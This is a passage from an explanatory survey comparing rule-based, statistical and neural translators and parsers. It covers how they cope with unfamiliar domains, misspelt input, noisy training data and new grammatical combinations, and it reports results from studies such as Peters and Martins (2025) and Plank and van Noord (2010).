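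The domain experiment may also understate what broad training can do, because it fine-tunes the model on a narrow set of translations before testing it. In a separate test on general text, the larger Llama 2 scored 43.6 after training on 10,000 sentence pairs, but only 40.0 after 10 million. Pang and colleagues suggest that too much translation data disturbs what the model learned in pretraining. A company that asks a language model to translate a contract skips this fine-tuning. Current models are also much stronger than Llama 2, so for major languages such as German, a loss of 40 points is probably a poor guide to what users can expect now.

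### Languages that broad training has missed

Translating text from an unfamiliar domain is still a problem for small languages. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (Setiawan, Merx and Lau, 2026) studies translation for Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers. Almost the only digital text in Dhao is the New Testament. This situation is common. As of August 2025, 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament but only 776 had a complete Old Testament, so a system that could learn from the New Testament and translate the Old would be useful.

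Setiawan and colleagues took a neural model pretrained on about 200 languages, trained it further on the New Testament in English and Dhao, and tested it on the first 500 verses of Genesis. Its score on chrF++, which counts shared sequences of letters and so gives some credit for a right stem with a wrong ending, fell from 36.2 to 27.1. Its score on a version of BLEU that works on pieces of words fell from 25.2 to 7.7. In English, 26% of the words in the Old Testament are missing from the training text, compared with 8% in unseen New Testament verses.

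Setiawan and colleagues next tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model from Google. It scored only 3.0 on the BLEU variant when translating directly, because it had learned practically no Dhao. It was much more useful for editing the neural model's drafts. Along with each draft, they gave it the English sentence, sentence pairs with similar words and a Dhao dictionary of about 2,400 entries taken from a linguist's grammar book.

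| System, tested on Genesis | chrF++ | BLEU variant |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model alone | 27.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini alone, no examples | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Neural draft, edited with the dictionary | 31.3 | 16.3 |
| Neural draft, edited with about 137 sentence pairs | 35.3 | 18.9 |
| Neural draft, edited with both | 35.2 | 19.9 |

The number of example sentences mattered more than how the program chose them. Most of the examples came from the New Testament, and leaving out those from the grammar book lowered the chrF++ score by only 0.3 points. So the editor improved the translation of Genesis mainly by making better use of text that the neural model had already trained on. It also removed some obvious failures, such as drafts in which the neural model repeated the same words endlessly.

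The final system nearly matched the neural model's New Testament score of 36.2 on chrF++, but was still more than 5 points short on the BLEU variant. This comparison does not show that the full system is robust, because the neural model was scored on the New Testament without an editor, and editing might have raised that score too.

Dhao is an extreme case, but the pattern also appears in Bhili, a language of western India. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) reports that a model trained to translate government text from Bhili into Hindi scored 60.1 chrF++ on other government text and 33.4 on school textbooks.

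The evidence from translation moderately supports the view that hand-built knowledge transfers better than a system trained mostly on one kind of text. It more strongly supports the value of broad data, since adding the missing domains helped far more than switching from one kind of learned system to another. The recent studies of language models left out rule-based translators, which still serve as baselines for some languages of Spain, so there has not really been a fair comparison between rules and broadly trained models. For a major language, a broadly trained model is probably the better choice for unfamiliar text, but that judgement is based on how much these models have improved rather than on a direct test against rules.

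## Translating noisy text and learning from noisy translations

The domain tests mostly used correctly spelt sentences, but real messages contain errors. The translations that systems learn from also contain errors, although these errors cannot harm hand-written rules.

### One missing letter

Suppose someone types "The gren cats sleep" into Apertium to translate it into Spanish. The English dictionary has no entry for "gren", so the word goes through the pipeline without a part of speech, and the rule that swaps an adjective and a noun does not apply. The rule that makes the article agree with the noun may also fail, because its pattern requires a known adjective between them. The output could be "El gren gatos duermen", with an English word, English word order and a singular article. One missing letter would then cause three errors, even though the system's Spanish grammar rules are all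 correct.

An error that produces another English word is harder for readers to spot. "The greed cats sleep" might be translated as "Los gatos de codicia duermen", which means "The cats of greed sleep", because "greed" is in the dictionary as a noun.

A neural translator probably has a single piece for "green" but has to split "gren" into smaller ones, such as "gr" and "en", whose numbers may carry little information about the colour. If similar misspellings were common in its training text, the translator may still write "verdes", usually with the right word order and agreement. Otherwise it has to rely on the context and could produce "Los gatos grises duermen", which is good Spanish but means "The grey cats sleep".

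### Early neural translators on misspelt text

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three neural translators on transcripts of TED talks. Nematus worked with pieces of words, char2char read and wrote single letters, and charCNN built a representation of each word from its letters.

They misspelt the source text in several ways. In one version, they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last alone. In others, they replaced one letter in each word with a neighbouring key or scrambled the whole word. They also collected real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and inserted one wherever they had a known misspelling of a word. This changed about 40% of the German words. These are the BLEU scores from German to English:

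| System | Clean | Letters swapped | Wrong key | Fully scrambled | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |

The artificial tests exaggerate the everyday problem, since few people make an error in every word. But people can read much of the garbled text. A German speaker easily translated a passage with scrambled letters inside the words, while char2char produced a sentence that kept repeating "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten".

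A spellchecker improved the translation of text with human errors in German but not in Czech. The errors lowered Google Translate's score from 38.7 to 18.6 in German, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spellchecker for each error raised it to 25.0. In Czech, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The spellchecker often listed many possible word endings, and choosing the right one would probably have required a good model of Czech grammar.

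Belinkov and Bisk also tried designing a model by hand to withstand scrambling. It represents each word by the average of its letters, so "green" and "egren" look identical, and it scored 27.5 on scrambled German. But it scored about 7 points lower than charCNN on clean text, and only 3.3 when the text contained wrong keys. In Czech, it scored just 3.7 even on clean text. As with the rotationally symmetric network, the built-in assumption protected against only one kind of change.

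### Training on misspellings

The other remedy was to misspell the training text. These are charCNN's German scores after different kinds of training:

| Errors in training text | Clean test | Wrong key | Fully scrambled | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Wrong keys | 32.9 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 3.0 | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 34.6 |
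| All three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of error made the model robust to that kind and to hardly any other. Training on a mix of all three made it robust to all three, but lowered its score on clean text by 3.5 points. Training on either kind of artificial error did not prepare the model for human errors, which included types that the artificial errors lacked. In a sample of about 40 human errors, roughly a third reflected how German sounds, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third were missing letters.

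The model's success with human errors may also be partly due to memorizing particular misspellings. The misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same table, which covered only 1,344 German words.

A later study got better results with artificial errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used a mixture of four kinds of artificial error and recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to human errors, while scores on clean text changed by less than a point. However, the same training made no significant difference on Reddit comments.

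In 2019, Rosales Núñez, Seddah and Wisniewski found in *A Comparison between NMT and PBSMT Performance for Translating Noisy User-Generated Content* that phrase-based systems translated French social media posts better than neural ones did. It was therefore reasonable at the time to think that neural translators were unusually fragile.

### The same errors in newer models

An early sign of change came from a 2020 competition on robust translation, where one team's general models scored higher on the noisy tests than on news (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*). The team credited its varied training data, although the noisy tests may have been easier.

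Peters and Martins (2025), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, made a much better-controlled comparison of four kinds of model:

- OPUS models are small neural translators, each trained from scratch on one language pair. They have between 74 million and 235 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.
- NLLB is a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on 202 languages.
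- Tower is a language model with 7 billion parameters, which its developers adapted from Llama 2 for translation.
- GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI, whose size and training data are not public.

Peters and Martins introduced one typing error into between 10% and 100% of the words in each text. They scored the output with COMET, a neural metric that compares a translation with both the source and a reference. For each model and kind of error, they then fitted a straight line through the losses:

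COMET points lost ≈ *s* × share of words with an error

The slope *s* is the estimated loss if every word contains an error. The last four columns below give it for translation from French to English:

| Model | Clean score | Letters swapped | Letter missing | Letter doubled | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 89.2 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 33.0 | 66.1 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 5.4 | 21.8 |
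| Tower | 89.6 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

All four models were almost equally good on clean text, so starting accuracy cannot explain the differences. When letters are swapped in a tenth of the words, the line predicts that OPUS loses 6.6 points and GPT-3.5 loses 0.6. OPUS was also the least robust in the other seven translation directions, for every kind of error. None of the open models used a technique designed to make it robust.

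This robustness has a drawback. NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as more letters in the French text were swapped, even where the translations got worse. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021), which scrambled the order of words instead of letters, suggests that a model can seem robust because it produces the expected sentence. This helps if the writer made a mistake, but not if the odd wording was deliberate.

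### Possible reasons for the improvement

The newer models are larger and were trained on more languages, but neither difference is enough to explain their robustness. Peters and Martins tested both explanations by adding M2M, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on many languages, and a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion. The smaller NLLB was about as robust as the full one, while M2M lost nearly as much as OPUS. Size may still matter, since an NLLB model with 600 million parameters was less robust than the larger NLLB models but more robust than M2M and OPUS.

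Another possible explanation is the way models split words into pieces. When every English word contained a wrong key, the average number of pieces per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, but only from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB. In Korean, Tower and GPT-3.5 split even correct words into many small pieces, so a misspelt word still shared many of them with the correct one. This pattern did not hold in the other languages, and even in Korean it doesn't predict the results very well. Tower's pieces changed much less than NLLB's when letters were swapped, yet Tower lost 26.2 points when translating into English, while NLLB lost 22.9.

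Peters and Martins left the cause open. More varied training text is a plausible cause, since it would include more misspellings like "gren". This would also fit GPT-3.5's results if, as seems likely, the model trained on much less Korean than English. GPT-3.5 lost 20.9 points from swapped letters when translating Korean to English, and at most 6.8 in every other direction. But no experiment here varied the training text while keeping the model the same, as the CLIP experiments did for images.

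### Tweets and Reddit comments

Models that were robust to artificial errors also did better on social media text, but by a smaller margin. On Reddit comments translated from English to French, OPUS scored 77.5, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. Only about 2.2% of the English words are misspelt, so the difficulty probably comes more from slang and unfamiliar topics than from spelling. Further training on Reddit translations raised OPUS's score to 79.4.

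To separate the effect of spelling from that of subject matter, Peters and Martins used a collection of posts, mostly from Twitter, in which people had corrected the non-standard words. They translated the original and corrected versions of each post and compared the estimated quality, using a metric that needs no reference translation. In the English posts, 6.9% of the words were non-standard. When translated into German, the original versions scored lower than the corrected ones by 6.5 points with OPUS, 2.7 with NLLB, 1.7 with Tower and 1.2 with GPT-3.5.

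OPUS thus lost between five and six times as much as GPT-3.5 on real posts, and 19 times as much on swapped letters in the same translation direction. The metrics differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that tests using only typing errors overstate the newer models' advantage. Understanding abbreviations such as "tbh" requires knowledge that isn't needed to correct a swapped letter.

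### Correcting the source first

Correcting noisy text before translating it takes fewer resources than building a robust translator. Peters and Martins tried JamSpell, a fast spellchecker that looks at three words at a time, and a neural corrector with 1.2 billion parameters. When at least half of the English words contained a typing error, the neural corrector raised the scores of OPUS's French translations by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB's and Tower's translations improved less, and GPT-3.5's got slightly worse. Correction did little harm on clean formal text, where the neural corrector lowered scores by at most 0.11 points.

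On Reddit comments, however, both correctors lowered every model's score by at least a point. This is partly because only 2.2% of the words are misspelt, or about one for every 45 correct words. A corrector that wrongly changes one in 45 correct words therefore introduces as many errors as it could remove, and slang and usernames are easy to mistake for misspellings. When Tower translated the comments, the neural corrector improved 29% of them and made 35% worse.

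Correcting text before translating it is therefore worthwhile when errors are frequent, the translator handles them poorly, and the corrector suits the kind of text. A rule-based translator probably handles errors poorly. In *Building an Environment for Unsupervised Automatic Email Translation*, Climent, Moré and Oliver (2003) already planned automatic correction for a system meant to translate emails at the Open University of Catalonia without human help.

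### A full stop too many

Some neural translators react to changes that most readers would barely notice. Jwalapuram (2023), in *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, added or removed a single punctuation mark at the end of sentences and translated them with commercial systems from Google, DeepL and Microsoft. Adding a full stop to Japanese sentences that had none substantially changed 21% to 31% of the English translations, depending on the company. For German, the range was 0% to 8%.

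In one Ukrainian example, adding a full stop changed DeepL's translation from "If you ever want to write to me again" to "If ever you do not want to write to me". More often, it changed the style. Without a full stop, the systems tended to produce headline-style translations, presumably because headlines in their training text lack full stops.

Most average scores changed by only a point or two, and some improved, so the problem is inconsistency more than lower quality. An added question mark can also justify a different translation. Jwalapuram removed the extra marks from the output before scoring because the metrics are also oversensitive to punctuation. One additional full stop lowers the BLEU score of otherwise identical English sentences by about 9 points.

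A translator like Apertium would probably pass this test easily, since few of its rules would depend on the final full stop. The three commercial systems were the December 2022 versions, and both they and the general language models have improved a great deal since. Misspellings and punctuation are probably smaller problems for the best current models, at least in widely used languages.

### Rule-based translators on tweets

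Measurements for rule-based translators are scarce. *Dublin City University at the TweetMT 2015 Shared Task* (Toral, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared ready-made rule-based systems with statistical ones on tweets. The rule-based systems were Apertium, for five translation directions, and Matxin, for Spanish to Basque. The phrase-based statistical system had the higher BLEU score in all six directions. Its lead was smallest from Portuguese to Spanish, at 30.5 against 27.5, and largest from Spanish to Basque, at 22.6 against 12.7.

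The comparison favoured the statistical systems. They had been trained on millions of words of tweets, and the team had tuned their language models on the same tweets used to calculate these scores. BLEU also tends to favour statistical output, as it did in the 2006 competition.

The tweets were also not very noisy. Most of those in the final test came from institutions that write formally, and the team had already expanded common abbreviations, such as "q" for the Spanish "que". Without scores on clean text from the same sources, we can't tell how much the noise hurt any system's translations. The study shows that rule-based translators could produce usable translations of tweets, but it does not measure their robustness to misspellings. A proper test would give Apertium and a neural translator the same sentences with and without errors, but no such test seems to have been published.

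### Errors in the training translations

Noise in the training data can damage a system's translations of even perfectly spelt text. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) took a good German–English collection of about 83 million words per language and added an equal amount of raw web text. The phrase-based system's BLEU score on news rose from 24.0 to 25.2, while the neural system's fell from 27.2 to 17.3.

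Of the 200 web pairs they examined, only 23% were acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other. Another 10% had German on both sides, and 10% had English on both.

To find out which errors did the damage, Khayrallah and Koehn created each kind artificially. These are the changes in BLEU when the bad pairs equalled the good ones in number:

| Pairs added to the training text | Neural | Phrase-based |
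|---|---|---|
| Mismatched sentences | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| German words in random order | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| English words in random order | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| French in place of German | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| French in place of English | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| English on both sides | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| German on both sides | −24.0 | −2.9 |

They also added very short pairs, like dictionary entries. Small amounts of pairs with up to five words on each side slightly improved both systems.

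Most of these losses are surprisingly small, given that half the training pairs were bad. The exception is untranslated German. When such pairs amounted to just 5% of the original collection, the neural system lost 9.6 points and the phrase-based one 0.2. At 20%, the neural system copied 60% of the German test sentences word for word. The phrase-based system never did this for more than one sentence.

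### Why the neural system copied

Khayrallah and Koehn concluded that the network had overfitted the copied pairs. Its translations improved early in training and then got worse as it learned to copy. A rough calculation shows how so few bad pairs could have such a large effect. If copies make up 5% of the original collection, they are about 4.8% of all pairs, and the model might learn to start copying with that probability. Once it has copied the first words, the rest is easy to predict, say with 99% probability per word. A real translation involves choices between synonyms and word orders, so its words might average 80%. For a sentence of 20 words:

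P(copy) ≈ 0.048 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.039

P(best translation) ≈ 0.952 × 0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.011

The copy is the most probable single output, even though the model strongly favours translating at the start. The percentages are invented, but the mechanism fits an earlier finding, cited by Khayrallah and Koehn, that copying got worse as the system considered more candidate translations. A phrase-based system is less prone to copying because it counts each phrase's translations separately. If 5% of the examples leave "grüne Katzen" in German, "green cats" remains far more probable.

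Training pairs with French in place of English did much less harm than copied sentences. Up to half of the training pairs had French output, but only 6.7% of the neural system's test translations were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the French pairs coming from a different kind of text, so the German sentences indicated which output language to use. The copied sentences came from the same collection as the good pairs and gave no such clue.

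A simple rule that deletes any pair whose two sides are identical removes the most harmful pairs, though near-copies are harder to catch. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning team in a 2019 competition on Reddit comments combined this rule with checks on language and sentence length. Cleaning raised the team's score by more than 5 BLEU points and greatly reduced hallucination.

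The evidence fairly strongly favours broadly trained models over narrowly trained ones for misspelt input, although the reason for their advantage is still uncertain. It does not support the prediction that hand-written grammar protects a translator from typing errors. Hand-written rules do have a clear advantage when training translations are bad, but this advantage matters less once developers have cleaned the data.

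## Parsing when the text type or sentence structure changes

Researchers have rarely tested rule-based and learned translators on the same unfamiliar text, but they have made that comparison for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "We fed the cats on the sofa", "We" is the subject of "fed", "cats" is its object, and the first "the" depends on "cats". The word "on" could depend on "cats", if the cats were on the sofa, or on "fed", if the feeding took place there. The usual score is the share of words with both the right link and the right label. A parser that gets only "on" wrong has six of the seven words right, or 86%.

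A hand-written grammar permits both readings of this sentence and rules out most other ways of linking the words. A ranking component usually chooses between the readings, using weights learned from sentences that linguists have annotated with the correct structure. A parser trained only on annotated sentences has no list of permitted structures, so it has to learn from the examples both what is grammatical and what is likely.

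### Three parsers for Dutch

Plank and van Noord (2010), in *Grammar-driven versus Data-driven*, investigated whether a change of domain affects grammar-driven or data-driven parsers more. Alpino, their grammar-driven parser, has more than 800 grammar rules, a large hand-written dictionary, and a component that ranks the possible analyses of each sentence. For 536 newspaper sentences, the grammar left 45,011 analyses, or about 84 per sentence, after learned filters had removed many unlikely ones. An arbitrary choice among them scored 76.6%, the ranking component scored 89.4%, and a perfect choice would have scored 95.7%. Alpino would therefore get about three quarters of the links between words right even if its ranking were useless.

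The two trained parsers were MST and Malt. MST gives a learned score to every possible link between two words and picks the tree with the highest total. Malt builds the tree step by step, using a learned classifier to choose each step. Neither contains anything specific to Dutch. Like the phrase-based translators, both use engineered features and are not neural networks.

Alpino's ranking component and both rivals learned from the same 7,136 newspaper sentences. Plank and van Noord then tested all three parsers on ten domains from Wikipedia, mostly articles about Belgium, and 13 from the Dutch Parallel Corpus, which includes medical texts, political speeches and articles about banking. To summarise the changes in score, they defined average domain variation:

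adv = Σᵢ wᵢ × (scoreᵢ − baseline)

The baseline is the parser's score on newspaper sentences held out from training, and wᵢ is domain *i*'s share of the words in the test. If a parser gains 1 point on a domain of 30,000 words and loses 5 points on a domain of 10,000, its adv is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5, or −0.5.

| Parser | Newspaper baseline | adv, Wikipedia | adv, Dutch Parallel Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
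| Alpino | 90.76% | +0.81 | +0.22 |
| MST | 83.63% | −2.2 | −0.27 |
| Malt | 79.95% | +0.59 | +0.40 |

Alpino was the most accurate parser by a wide margin. Alpino and Malt were both significantly more robust than MST, and their robustness did not differ significantly from each other. When the two corpora are weighted by size, Malt gains about 0.5 points overall and Alpino about 0.4, while MST loses 0.8. Malt was therefore closer in robustness to the grammar-based Alpino than to MST, which learned from the same sentences as Malt, as we would expect under the third view.

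A weakness of this measure is that gains and losses cancel out, so a parser that gained 10 points on half the text and lost 10 on the other half would have an adv of zero. Plank and van Noord considered using the standard deviation across domains, which would have ranked Malt as the least steady parser on the Dutch Parallel Corpus. They rejected it because it ignores both the baseline and the size of each domain. The domain shift was also mild, since two of the three parsers did slightly better on the new text than on newspapers.

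Two features of the experiment probably biased it in opposite directions. Annotators produced the test data by correcting Alpino's output and may have left some debatable choices unchanged, which would favor Alpino. Plank and van Noord accepted this slight bias so that every domain would follow the same annotation scheme. MST and Malt, however, received part-of-speech tags from Alpino, while Alpino parsed plain sentences. On a separate Dutch test, these tags raised MST's score from 78.7% to 82.1%. The tags gave the trained parsers some hand-written knowledge, which may also have made them more robust.

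### Unknown words and incomplete parses

Much of Alpino's robustness seems to come from how it handles unknown words. In *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains* (Plank, 2010), the accuracy of MST and Malt on Wikipedia articles tended to fall as the share of unknown words rose (correlations of −0.39 and −0.28), but Alpino's did not. Alpino's dictionary lacked at most about 2% of an article's words, whereas the newspaper training sentences usually lacked well over 10%.

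Alpino uses heuristics to handle numbers, compounds and proper names among the few words its dictionary lacks. A rule for compounds could recognise "kattenmand" (cat basket) as a noun because it ends in the noun "mand". Apertium, by contrast, passes an unknown word like "gren" along without a part of speech. This difference can matter a lot in texts like three Wikipedia articles about bicycle races, which consist mostly of lists of past winners. Alpino and Malt parsed these articles very accurately, but MST had its lowest scores on them.

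When no analysis covers a whole sentence, Alpino falls back on a partial parse. Its accuracy hardly varied with sentence length. Earlier work on a grammar-based parser for English had found a correlation of −0.61 between accuracy and average sentence length, because the grammar often had no full analysis for long sentences. Alpino's developers had spent years parsing large amounts of varied text and using the failures to find and fill gaps in the hand-written grammar and the dictionary.

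Plank and van Noord also retrained the parsers without any features that referred to particular words. Their longer paper, *Dutch Dependency Parser Performance Across Domains*, compares each reduced parser with its own newspaper score:

| Parser | Newspapers, full | Newspapers, reduced | Wikipedia adv, full | Wikipedia adv, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino | 90.75% | 89.36% | +0.81 | +0.77 |
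| MST | 83.63% | 73.14% | −2.2 | −0.44 |
| Malt | 79.95% | 73.67% | +0.59 | +1.3 |

Without word features, MST became much less accurate but also more robust, presumably because it could no longer rely on words that are common in newspapers and rare elsewhere. The original workshop paper reports that the reduced MST lost 11 points on Wikipedia, but it measures this loss from the full parser's baseline, so most of it comes from removing the features and would occur on any text. Alpino's small loss is not quite comparable with the others, because Alpino kept its dictionary and only its ranking component lost the word features.

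### A grammar for English

The results for English were more favourable to hand-built grammar. *On Different Approaches to Syntactic Analysis Into Bi-Lexical Dependencies* (Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues, 2013) compared a parser that uses the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built grammar with a ranking component, with two strong trained parsers. Bohnet and Nivre's parser builds links step by step, as Malt does, and the Berkeley parser learns its own grammar from annotated sentences. All three had the same 33,783 training sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, nearly five times as many as in the Dutch study.

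| Test text | Berkeley | Bohnet–Nivre | English Resource Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 86.7% | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| Wikipedia | 80.3% | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Brown Corpus | 79.8% | 78.1% | 89.9% |
| Essay on open-source software | 78.1% | 77.7% | 90.0% |
| Spoken dialogues | 74.4% | 75.3% | 90.2% |

The trained parsers lost between 6 and 12 points on the new texts, while the grammar-based parser lost less than 2. The grammar-based parser's higher starting accuracy does not explain the difference. When Ivanova and colleagues switched to ordinary punctuation rules and simpler word categories, the Bohnet–Nivre parser scored 91.6% on the *Journal*, close to the grammar-based parser's 92.4%. On Wikipedia, the Bohnet–Nivre parser fell to 84.6%, while the grammar-based parser scored 91.6%.

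The dictionary probably explains some of this. On the *Journal*, the grammar's lead was especially large for prepositions, whose attachment often depends on the word before them. For example, the dictionary lists "look" as a verb that can take "for", which is true in dialogue as well as in newspapers, so the grammar can parse "look for peace" correctly.

The grammar's developers had used the essay and the dialogues while building it, so those texts were not really new to it. The Wikipedia text was new to all three parsers, and the developers had hardly used the Brown Corpus in building the grammar.

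A more serious problem is that the test left out many of the sentences on which a grammar would fail. Annotators chose among the analyses that the grammar proposed, and sentences with no acceptable analysis were dropped, which removed about 15% of the original text. Gaps in coverage can add up quickly within a sentence, so the grammar might fail on more sentences in a new domain, and this experiment would not measure that loss. Ivanova and colleagues suggest handing such sentences to a trained parser. This would make sense in practice, but the combined system's robustness would then depend partly on the trained parser.

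### A neural parser against the same grammar

By 2021, a neural parser had overtaken the English Resource Grammar on newspaper text. *Comparing Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Models for English Resource Semantic Parsing* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examines semantic parsing, which produces a representation of a sentence's meaning. For "They managed to house and feed the poor", the output should show that "they" both house and feed "the poor".

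The neural parser learned from about 35,000 annotated sentences and used a pretrained network to represent the words. It scored 95.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct meaning. ACE, a parser that uses the grammar, scored 93.7, or 94.6 counting only the sentences it could parse. As in the earlier English study, the data already excluded many sentences that the grammar could not handle, this time about 11%.

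Cao and colleagues did not test a new domain, but they did examine rare constructions, which give some idea of how the parsers would handle structural change. These are the percentages that each parser got right:

| Construction | Example | ACE | Neural parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | "pilot union" | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Verb with particle | "set up two companies" | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| Caused motion | "The audience laughed Bob off the stage" | 41.1% | 55.0% |
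| "Way" construction | "Frank dug his way out of prison" | 7.1% | 4.0% |

The training sentences contained only 12 examples of caused motion and none of the "way" construction. Adding more sentences of the same kind barely helped, because these patterns remained rare. The grammar did badly for a similar reason. Its dictionary had no suitable entry for "laugh" with an object and a destination, which the verb does not normally take. Someone would have to add such an entry by hand for every verb that people might use this way.

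Broader training has helped with some unusual constructions but not others. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3 70B could interpret creative uses of familiar constructions. They still failed to distinguish constructions with the same syntax but different meanings, and did much worse than people.

### New combinations of known parts

Natural text mixes new words, new topics and new structures, so researchers have built artificial tests that change only how known parts combine. In one such test, SCAN, a program has to turn commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained many small neural networks on subsets of SCAN's 20,910 commands.

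When the test commands were a random sample, the best network got 99.8% right. In a harder version, the networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. In another version, the training data included "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, but "jump" only on its own. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In another run, the score was 38% with 8 different combinations of "jump" in the training data and 88% with 32. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed examples of it with each new verb.

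A person could write the missing rule in one line:

translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*)

A hand-written rule for SCAN commands works for any verb that has a translation. Such rules would score 100% on SCAN, but this would be weak evidence of their robustness, because rules of the same kind generated the data, an advantage that people who write real grammars don't have.

Lake and Baroni saw the same problem in a small translation experiment. They added an invented adjective to an English–French training set by repeating "I am daxy" 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with the word, failing even on "you are daxy". A rule-based translator like Apertium would probably have needed only one dictionary entry to translate all eight.

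### From commands to sentences

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the idea closer to ordinary English. Their test asks for the meaning of a sentence as a logical formula. For "A cat smiled", the answer is:

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

This means that some x₁ is a cat and is the one who smiles in the event x₂. An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

COGS has 21 kinds of new combination. In 18 of them, a known word appears in a known structure that it did not appear in during training. For example, a network may train on "A hedgehog ate the cake" and then have to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three kinds involve new structures. In one of them, the training sentences include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the phrase with "on" belongs to the object, but never attach such a phrase to a subject. The test then includes "The cake on the table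 burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training.

The three networks that Kim and Linzen trained scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but 16–35% on the new combinations, and close to zero on the new structures. Making one network five times larger did not help. Kim and Linzen noted that rule-based semantic parsers handle such combinations by design, but did not test one.

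*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) came closer to such a test. It compared BART, a pretrained network that writes the formula piece by piece, with two parsers, the AM parser and LeAR, that have built-in ways of combining the meanings of a sentence's parts. Neither parser has a hand-written grammar like Alpino's. In the AM parser, a neural network assigns a fragment of meaning to each word and predicts how the fragments connect. Fixed operations then combine them, either by filling a slot, such as the eater in "eat", or by attaching a modifier.

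| Parser | Known structures | Modified subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| AM parser | 100% | 49% | 100% | 41% |
| AM parser with distance feature | 100% | 78% | 100% | 99% |
| LeAR | 100% | 93% | 100% | 99% |

BART did just as badly when Weißenhorn and colleagues gave it the correct grammatical tree with each sentence. The network therefore needed a way to apply the grammar to larger structures, in addition to the grammar itself. Pretraining had not provided that ability either, at least at BART's scale.

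The AM parser's results show that a built-in assumption has to fit the data. In "a ball in a bowl on the table on the floor", COGS always attaches each phrase to the noun just before it, a convention that real English does not follow. The basic AM parser was often uncertain where to attach phrases in the middle of such a chain. Adding a feature that recorded the distance between words let it learn the convention and raised its score from 41% to 99%.

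Some of BART's failures may have had little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas strongly affect scores. When researchers rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, small networks scored low but above zero on new structures, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025). The near-zero scores therefore exaggerate the weakness, but the gap between BART and the other parsers is so wide that notation alone probably doesn't explain it.

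### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer systems have largely solved SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, which was trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's own commands. It scored 99.6% with the help of a library of schemas for SCAN. An ordinary network trained on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new templates. This is some support for broad training, since training on many grammars worked better than training on many examples from one.

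General language models also do well. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested models with a few worked examples in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 93% of SCAN commands right and DeepSeek-V3 92%, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model got 25%. Most models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning first. SCAN may have been in these models' training data, since it has been public for years. It is probably easy for the strongest models of 2026, which are much more capable.

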